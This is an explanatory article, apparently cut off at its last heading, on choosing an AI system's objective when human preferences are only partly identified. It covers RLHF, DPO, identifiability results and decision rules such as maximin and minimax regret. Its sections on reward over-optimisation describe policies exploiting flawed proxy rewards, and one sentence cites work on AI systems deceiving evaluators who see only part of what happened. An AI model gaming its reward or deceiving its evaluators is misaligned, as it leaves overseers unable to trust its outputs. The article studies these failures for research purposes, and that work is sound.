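# Choosing an AI system's objective when human preferences are only partly known

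## Why is it hard to give an AI system the right objective?

Many AI systems learn to act by maximising an objective, a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes. Designers either write that rule themselves or estimate it from what people do or which of two results they prefer. The rule is meant to represent what people want, but it usually does so imperfectly, because people cannot spell out everything they care about and the evidence fits many different rules. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, shares this problem with econometrics and decision theory, which studied versions of it long before today's AI systems existed.

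*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. An operator runs an engine with low or high mileage and decides each period whether to keep or replace it. People see an engine at one of these mileages and say which action they prefer, considering only that period's payoff. A reward function assigns a number to each step and serves as the objective. Two reward functions explain people's answers equally well.

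| Mileage | Action | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The answers depend only on the gap between keeping and replacing, which is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage in both columns. Yet the two columns lead to opposite maintenance plans. Under A, Rawat's exact solution puts the long-run value of replacing a high-mileage engine at 4.31 and of keeping it at 4.08, so the operator should replace it. Under B, running a high-mileage engine earns 0.30 a period, more than anything else in the table, and the engine stays at high mileage, so the operator should never replace it. B looks unreasonable to anyone who knows that newer engines are worth more, but the comparisons don't include that information.

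The engine problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. It consists of states $s$ (low or high mileage), actions $a$ (keep or replace), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average,

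$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The figures 4.31 and 4.08 are the values, in this sense, of replacing or keeping the engine now and then acting optimally.

### Where objectives come from

In a board game, the designer can write the reward function down directly, with one point for a win and none for a loss. Few other tasks allow that. A platform can reward its recommendation algorithm for clicks, but clicks track only loosely what its users would want on reflection. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it effectively impossible to directly specify a single reward function for the full range of human values.

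Comparisons are easier to come by. Someone who could not sensibly put a number on a paragraph can usually tell which of two paragraphs is better. Developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, on many such judgements. The usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$,

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

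If two options have equal rewards, people choose each one half the time. In the engine case, the gap of 0.7 means that people favour keeping a high-mileage engine about 67% of the time, and the gap of 1.5 means that they favour keeping a low-mileage one about 82% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so comparisons can identify reward differences but never absolute levels, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

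Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the predominant method for fitting language models to human preferences, has three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers that people have written. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. People compare pairs of model-generated responses, and developers fit a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons.
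3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to score well on $\hat r$, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this difference. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{\hat r/\tau}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this solution to fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a single reward function.

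Point-optimisation means choosing one estimated reward function and maximising it as if it were correct. It is the default because standard reinforcement learning algorithms need one number for every response, and the fitting procedure produces one function. Training also samples far more responses than people could judge as it runs, so a learned score has to stand in for their judgments. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the result as a proxy "optimized as if it were the objective".

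When the data are consistent with several reward functions, developers use a convention to choose one, such as setting the average reward to zero. This does no harm for a chatbot that answers isolated prompts, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither their ranking nor the best policy. In the engine example, however, the function that DPO's convention selects when A generates the preferences is B, which differs from A by one constant at low mileage (−0.76) and another at high mileage (+0.10). These constants change the plan because the operator's actions determine which mileage comes next. A language model that works through a long task is closer to the engine than to the chatbot, because each action shapes the next situation.

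### Reward over-optimisation

In a well-documented failure of point-optimisation, a policy's score on the proxy reward (the reward that the system actually optimises, in place of what people want) can keep rising with further training after real quality has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score throughout.

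The gold score rose and then fell. One of their two optimisation methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at the starting model's level by $d=\alpha/\beta$. They settled on this form with data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Bigger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The KL penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping early would have done, a result that Gao and his co-authors thought might depend on their training settings.

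*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a model that gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a third answer 2% of the time. The answers' true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward model's score mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third answer, so that answer scores highest. Nobody would notice the error in everyday output, because the reward model ranks the two common answers correctly and the third rarely appears. Optimisation then shifts probability towards the third answer, so a rare bad answer becomes a frequent one.

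Newer experiments confirm the effect and show how it depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels. This growth is very slow. Taken at face value, the theoretical form implies that doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would require a trillion, the fourth power of the original number. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, because a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and his co-authors have not yet tested the law with human labels or with full policy training.

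Optimising a flawed proxy does not always end up lowering the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on conditions, true reward may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that only select among finished responses, but it goes too far in treating decline as the eventual fate of any flawed score under enough pressure. For example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives the wrong number for every response, yet best-of-$n$ sampling against it does no damage. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

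The gold-model experiments also leave out part of the difficulty, because the same model labels the data and defines success. Every label therefore carries information about exactly what counts, and more labels help, even if slowly. Human judgements are not guaranteed to carry this information, so collecting more of them may not help.

### Sampling error and identification error

Statisticians distinguish two ways of being wrong. Sampling error comes from having too few observations, and it shrinks as more arrive. Identification error comes from the kind of observation, and it remains however many arrive. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, illustrate the difference with surveys that many people do not answer. Let $p$ be the share of people who respond, $m_1$ the average answer among them, and $m_0$ the average answer that the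 others would have given. The population average is

$$m = p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0.$$

The survey gives the share of people who responded, $p$, and their average answer, $m_1$, but no information about $m_0$, the average answer among people who did not respond. For a yes-or-no question, $m_0$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the range of possible values for the overall average, $m$, is exactly as wide as the share of people who did not respond.

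In an American election poll of May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded. Without assumptions about those who did not respond, his support in the population could have been anything from 0.7% to 99.4%. Increasing the number of respondents from 1,000 to 100,000 at the same response rate would cut the ordinary margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 0.3, but it would not narrow that range.

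Pollsters report a single figure because they assume that, after weighting, non-respondents resemble respondents. Under the weaker assumption that the two groups differ by at most 5 points, Trump's support lies between about 49.5% and 59.3%, which does not settle whether he had a majority. Only another assumption or a different type of data can narrow this range. Manski calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less believable the conclusion.

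In reward learning, the missing information is how people would answer comparisons that nobody made or could make. Ten million more keep-or-replace judgements would give very precise estimates of the two gaps in the engine table, but A and B would still be tied. We could separate them by asking whether it is better, this period, to be running a low-mileage engine or a high-mileage one. The same problem arises when people compare video clips of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes none of their preferences, yet *Parenting* (2019) describes a task in which optimising the shifted reward causes an irreversible side effect that the person did not want. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) examines evaluators who see only part of what happened, and finds that ambiguity about the objective can remain even when their choice probabilities are known exactly.

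Developers can fill gaps in their knowledge of human preferences with assumptions, such as that evaluators saw everything relevant. But the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the developers' conclusions. This is the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which also applies to pollsters.

### The feasible set

The alternative is to consider all the candidates. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term feasible set for the reward functions that remain equally plausible given the feedback. The set depends on the assumptions as well as the data, since each assumption rules out some candidates. The reward is only partially identified if more than one candidate would remain even with unlimited data of a given kind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that a designer who only wants a good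 policy can ignore this ambiguity when every candidate leads to the same policy. A and B lead to different policies, and a designer who faces a set like theirs has four main ways to respond.

Point-optimisation takes one reward function from the set, usually the best fit or the one that a convention selects, and maximises it. Bayesian expected value assigns a probability to each reward function and chooses the policy with the highest average value under those probabilities. Maximin chooses the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best available policy under each reward function, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

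## How much can human choices reveal about what people want?

In the engine example, keep-or-replace answers cannot distinguish reward function A from B, but other evidence might, such as a record of what the operator does over many years. Still, each kind of evidence leaves some reward functions indistinguishable. This is true even for one person with settled preferences, and weighing that person's welfare against other people's is a further problem.

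### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into data, for example into the choices of a person with that reward function. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, even unlimited data from that source cannot separate $R_1$ from $R_2$. A second function, $g$, turns a reward function into whatever the designer needs, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

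$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

In the engine example, $f$ gives the answers to the survey and $g$ gives the maintenance plan. A and B produce the same answers but different plans, so the survey fails the test. It would pass if the designer only wanted to predict how people will answer more keep-or-replace questions.

Better processing cannot fix this kind of failure, because nothing a designer computes from the data can remove its ambiguity. No reward model fitted to the survey answers alone, however large, can recover the right plan.

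### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward function never affect the best policy. The best-known is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The adjustments cancel over time because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This term is the same for every plan from that state, so the ranking of plans does not change.

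In the engine example, the long-run values of 4.31 and 4.08 under A hold if the discount factor is 0.9, replacement always restores low mileage, and a low-mileage engine has a 50% chance of reaching high mileage each period the operator keeps it. If high mileage has a potential of 1 and low mileage has a potential of 0, moving from low to high mileage adds 0.9 to the reward, staying at high mileage subtracts 0.1, and moving from high to low subtracts 1.

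| Mileage | Action | Reward function A | A after shaping (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −1.50 |

At high mileage, shaping A raises the immediate advantage of keeping the engine from 0.7 to 1.6. It also lowers the long-run value of replacing the engine from 4.31 to 3.31 and that of keeping it from 4.08 to 3.08, so replacing is still better by 0.23. Because the immediate advantage changes, the survey can distinguish A from its shaped version, although a designer could safely confuse the two. The survey cannot distinguish A from B, which a designer needs to do.

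### What each kind of evidence determines

Someone who watches a perfect decision-maker learns which actions are best in each state, but not by how much. An operator with reward function A replaces every high-mileage engine, and would do the same if keeping one reduced long-run reward by 23 instead of 0.23. Skalse and colleagues show that reward functions with the same optimal actions can give the states any values and make inferior actions worse by any amount. This ambiguity doesn't matter to a designer who only wants the best policy for the same environment. The evidence is weaker if the observer sees only the states that the decision-maker visits, because rewards elsewhere can then vary almost freely.

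People who occasionally make mistakes reveal more about what they want than people who always choose the best action. In the standard model of noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, people make worse mistakes less often, so an observer can infer how bad a mistake is from how often people make it. Two kinds of ambiguity remain: potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among the states that might follow it.

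Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what is left for a closely related model, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function that depends on the state and action contains $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ remain free. For the engine, behaviour supplies two of the four numbers. Cao and his co-authors prove that an observer can choose any long-run value $v(s)$ for each state and find exactly one reward function that fits:

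$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on unpredictability and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. Behaviour determines the first term. The rest is potential shaping with $\Phi=-v$, averaged over the possible next states.

Comparisons can reveal more about the reward. If people compare sequences of states and actions of any length, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited data would determine the reward of every transition that can occur. This result requires very flexible questions, including whether a single step is better than nothing at all, and the engine survey included no such questions. If people compare only complete histories from the possible starting states, their choices leave some potential shaping undetermined.

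The result also depends on people making mistakes. If they always chose the better sequence, however small the difference, the data would show only how they rank the sequences. Skalse and his co-authors find that error-free comparisons can be too ambiguous to determine the best policy when outcomes involve chance, while most of the other data sources they study are sufficient if the environment stays the same. They also caution that the advantage of noisy data depends on the noise following the assumed formula exactly.

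### New environments

Designers often want to learn a reward function in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another, such as the real world. Ambiguity that was harmless in the first environment can then cause failures. Suppose that 40% of engine replacements start to fail and leave the old engine in place. Under A, replacing a high-mileage engine is still slightly better than keeping it, at 2.43 against 2.39. But if the designer had learned the shaped table and carried it over as fixed payoffs, keeping the engine would score higher, at 1.00 against 0.73. The shaped table's payoff for replacement includes a deduction of 1 for the move to low mileage, and that deduction now applies even when the replacement fails.

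A designer could avoid this error by recording a separate reward for each next state, but behaviour may not reveal what those rewards are. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the designer infers from behaviour that its average reward is zero. A and B could be worth +1 and −1, or −5 and +5. If the probability of A rises to 80%, the average becomes +0.6 with the first pair of values and −3 with the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for each state and action whose transition probabilities change, the learned reward could have any average in the new environment. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

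Observing the same person in more than one environment can close much of this gap. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy in this setting because tasks never end. Each environment leaves $n$ free values, but the same reward function must satisfy the formula in both, which gives $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknowns. Two actions can be enough if the equations aren't redundant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when two environments differ enough.

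These results assume that the person wants the same things in both environments and that the observer knows how the person plans, including how they discount the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the framework to agents that depart from standard exponential discounting, but an observer still needs some model of how wants lead to actions.

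### Separating goals from mistakes

An operator who never replaces an engine may have reward function B and plan perfectly, or may have reward function A and consider only the current period, in which keeping a high-mileage engine gives a reward of 0.20 and replacing it gives −0.50. The operator's choices would be the same in both cases, however long anyone watched, but only the short-sighted operator would benefit from advice to replace the engine.

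Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Building on a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever policy an AI system adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

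The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
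- The person dislikes doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations can be written as a program little longer than a description of the person's behaviour. A correct explanation cannot be much shorter, because it also has to reproduce that behaviour. Simplicity is not even a reliable guide to whether someone wants a thing or its opposite, because every sensible explanation has a reversed version of similar length, in which the person wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

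The argument has two weak points. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that it would have to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Also, "similar length" means within a constant that depends on the programming language. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as likely a priori. Simplicity might therefore favour the sensible explanation over its reverse, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

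People infer one another's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with their theorem because people must share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Some of these assumptions can be very weak. For example, assuming that people would rather make a correct decision than an incorrect one is enough to rule out the reversed explanation in many settings. The theorem shows that goals can't be inferred from behaviour without any assumptions, but it doesn't show that inference needs a complete theory of human psychology.

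### Decisions under uncertainty

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows how much choices can reveal under a few assumptions. In one example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and $1-c$ the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The doctor's best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$. A doctor who starts treating at 20% therefore considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

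Clear-cut cases reveal nothing about this trade-off. If tests always showed for certain who was having a heart attack, every doctor would make the same decisions whatever their value of $c$. Uncertain cases reveal where the doctor draws the line. To estimate $c$ within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c=1$, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

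The method also works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, a formula of the same form applies. If not, the method requires a further technical condition and more data, because halving the error can take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

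This is a partial answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, because it adds the kind of assumption they say is necessary. The doctor must prefer correct decisions and do as well as possible within some limited set of decision rules. Laidlaw and Russell show that $c$ can remain unidentified even with unlimited data if we assume only that the doctor's results are close to optimal. They also assume that the observer knows how symptoms relate to heart attacks and that the doctor minimises expected cost. Their analysis covers single decisions between two options, so it doesn't help with an operator who may be planning badly over time.

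### How the model of choice changes the answer

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that people judge a short sequence by its partial return, the total reward received during the sequence. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. Their model scores a sequence by its regret, the long-run value lost by departing from the best actions:

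$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best long-run value achievable from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in that state and acting optimally afterwards. The probability that a person prefers one sequence to another follows the usual logistic formula, except that it increases with lower regret instead of higher reward.

In one illustration, a clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends before the car hits it. In a second clip, another car scrapes a wall but avoids a crash. The first clip has the higher total reward because it doesn't include the crash. Someone who prefers the second clip may do so because the driving is better. A learner that assumes people choose by partial return, the total reward within each clip, would have to conclude that scraping a wall is more rewarding than driving towards one.

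The choice of model also changes the engine plan. When 67% of people favour keeping a high-mileage engine, the partial-return model implies that keeping it gives 0.7 more reward this period, which isn't enough to determine the best plan. The regret model implies that keeping it is better in the long run, so the operator should never replace it. If A is the true reward function and people were judging only the current period, that plan is wrong. If they were instead judging long-run value under A, 56% would favour replacement, and a learner using the partial-return model would wrongly conclude that replacement has the higher immediate reward.

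Knox and his co-authors prove that unlimited comparisons identify the best policies if people's choices follow the regret model. The partial-return model lacks this guarantee, partly because comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward, as with the equal-length video clips mentioned earlier. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to each step's reward makes it best to avoid the goal forever. The partial-return model performed catastrophically in some of their grid-world tasks until they added a workaround for this problem.

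To test whether the regret model or the partial-return model better describes people's choices, researchers taught 50 people the payoffs in a simulated delivery task and collected 1,812 comparisons from them. The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The two models therefore gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57% and 54%, so neither predicted individual answers well. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always did. Participants had learned the payoffs beforehand, which probably made good decisions easier to recognise than in an unfamiliar task.

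### Which option is better, and by how much

Ordinal feedback gives only an order, while cardinal feedback also measures the size of each difference. Knox and colleagues show why size matters by comparing a safe option worth nothing with a gamble that has equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it is right. If the prize were 9, it would be worth −0.5, and taking it would be wrong. People who compare the outcomes without error rank winning first, the safe option second and losing last in both cases, so we can't tell from their rankings whether to gamble. We could tell if we asked them to choose between the gamble and the safe option.

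The same problem arises when training a language model improves one kind of answer but makes another worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. The other improves the writing on the two remaining prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always choose the best available model, even when all the preferences belong to one developer. Such trade-offs occur in training. In one run of direct preference optimisation, the model did worse than at the start on 27% of the prompts they tracked.

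This theorem is compatible with the earlier result that noisy comparisons can reveal the whole reward function, because the two use different data. In the theorem, the algorithm learns only which response in each pair is better. In the earlier result, it learns the exact probability of each choice, and these probabilities are assumed to reflect how much better one response is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice probabilities reflect the size of the difference. Nearly everyone would prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with an obvious typo, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry formula treats these improvements as equally large because people choose them equally often. Real datasets also usually contain only one judgement for each pair, which is not enough to estimate a probability directly.

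Whitfill and Slocum instead propose asking people how much they would pay for the better response. They prove that this identifies the best model if the data cover every prompt and pair of responses, and if a person's utility rises in proportion to money. Five annotators provided more than 25,000 such judgements, and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Training on these judgements reduced the error in predicting other stated amounts by 56% compared with training on ordinary comparisons. This test favours the new data, because it scores both methods on predicting stated amounts, which only one was trained on. It shows that the annotators' answers follow a consistent pattern, but not that the amounts reflect what they care about, and nobody had to pay. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict Bradley–Terry because their distribution isn't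 logistic. That argument is weak, because Bradley–Terry assumes that the noise in a single comparison is logistic, not that the size of improvements follows a logistic distribution across prompts.

### An example from economics

Economists face the same problem when they use people's working hours to predict the effects of a tax. Manski (2014) points out in *Identification of income-leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy* that standard theory assumes people want more income and more leisure, but does not specify how they trade one for the other. He finds that a person's current hours may narrow the range of hours they would work under a new tax, or may reveal nothing about them.

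A past choice may not show how someone will respond when their options change. Suppose someone has 80 hours a week to divide between work and leisure, earns $20 an hour, and chooses to work 40 hours for $800. A 25% tax then reduces their wage to $15. They can no longer earn $800 for 40 hours of work, and every option they now have is equal to or worse than one they already turned down. Their earlier choice therefore doesn't indicate whether they will work more or less.

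Now suppose the government also pays everyone $200 a week. Working 40 hours brings in $800 again. Working 50 would bring in $950, but the person could previously have earned $1,000 for those hours and chose not to. If their preferences are stable, they will not work more than 40 hours. They might work any number fewer, because the payment makes shorter hours more attractive than before.

Manski then adds assumptions, for instance that groups facing different choices have the same distribution of preferences. This is like observing one person in several environments, but with different people in each. Even so, he generally finds only partial identification. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that research on discrete choice since the 1970s has mainly avoided this result by assuming, for simplicity, that preferences follow a distribution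 of a specified form. An earlier version of Manski's study, *Identification of Preferences and Evaluation of Income Tax Policy* (2012), concludes that a government with only partial knowledge of preferences may be unable to rank the tax policies it is considering.

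## How do the decision rules differ when several objectives remain possible?

Suppose a designer is choosing among three policies for a news app, and two reward functions fit readers' comparisons equally well. Under $r_1$ readers mainly want entertainment, and under $r_2$ they mainly want to be informed. Policy A shows only entertainment, B adds some news, and C shows short news summaries. (The letters here stand for policies, not reward functions as in the engine example.) The table gives the long-run value of each policy under each reward function.

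| Policy | Value under $r_1$ | Value under $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

A is best if $r_1$ is right and C is best if $r_2$ is right, so the designer cannot just choose the best policy. Decision theory usually deals with uncertainty about facts, such as how a disease will spread. Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, points out that it also covers uncertainty about which welfare function to maximise, for instance when a planner wants to satisfy people's preferences but doesn't know them.

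Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, and $\mathcal{R}$ for the feasible set, here $r_1$ and $r_2$. One policy $\pi'$ weakly dominates another policy $\pi$ if

$$V_r(\pi')\ge V_r(\pi)\ \text{ for every } r\in\mathcal{R},\quad\text{and}\quad V_r(\pi')>V_r(\pi)\ \text{ for at least one.}$$

B would dominate a policy worth 6 under $r_1$ and 2 under $r_2$, written (6, 2). Nearly all decision theorists agree that a designer should discard dominated policies, although Manski notes that they can be difficult to find in practice. None of A, B and C dominates another, and the rules disagree about which to choose.

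### Five rules

Point-optimisation maximises $V_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for a single estimate $\hat r$. If the estimate is $r_1$, it selects A, and it would still select A if A were worth −1,000 under $r_2$. The usual reason for working with one candidate is simplicity. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) finds this reasoning in the work of the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman admitted that choosing among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well must be partly arbitrary, but he did not explain why scientists should choose only one. Manski knows of no work showing that choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to better decisions.

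Bayesian expected value gives each reward function a probability $p(r)$ and selects the policy with the highest average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} p(r)\,V_r(\pi).$$

If $r_1$ has a probability of 0.6, A is worth 6, B is worth 5.4 and C is worth 4, so A is again the best choice. A is best when the probability of $r_1$ is above one half, B when it is between one quarter and one half, and C when it is below one quarter.

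Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, selects the policy with the highest worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ V_r(\pi).$$

The lowest values of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 4, so maximin selects C. No policy here does better under $r_2$ than under $r_1$, so each policy's lowest value is its value under $r_2$, and maximin gives the same result as point-optimising $r_2$.

Minimax regret goes back to Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951 in a review of Wald's book. As Dominitz and Manski recount, Savage thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst case. Regret is the gap between a policy's value and the best value available under the same reward function, and the rule minimises the largest such gap:

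$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}V_r(\pi')-V_r(\pi)\Big].$$

The best available values are 10 under $r_1$ and 4 under $r_2$. Subtracting each entry from the best in its column gives the regrets.

| Policy | Regret under $r_1$ | Regret under $r_2$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |

B has the smallest maximum regret, although it isn't the best policy under either reward function.

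The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism, also in 1951. His rule weights a policy's best case by $\alpha$ and its worst case by $1-\alpha$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Big[\alpha\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}V_r(\pi)+(1-\alpha)\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}V_r(\pi)\Big].$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives maximin, and setting $\alpha=1$ gives maximax, which considers only the best case. (Some authors put $\alpha$ on the worst case instead.) With $\alpha=0.4$, A scores 4, B scores 4.6 and C scores 4, so the rule selects B. In this table $\alpha$ works like the probability of $r_1$, because every policy does at least as well under $r_1$ as under $r_2$. But $\alpha$ represents an attitude to uncertainty rather than a belief about which reward function is right.

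The rules can also lead to different decisions on real data. In *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, Cui (2021) used a survey of 3,010 young men to ask who would earn more by continuing their education beyond high school. The data gave only a range for each man's chance of earning above the median wage with more education, and another range for his chance without it. For one of the men, maximax selected more education, while maximin and minimax regret selected no further education. Cui concludes that under this kind of uncertainty, called partial identification, a decision can be optimal only relative to a chosen rule.

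### Randomised choice

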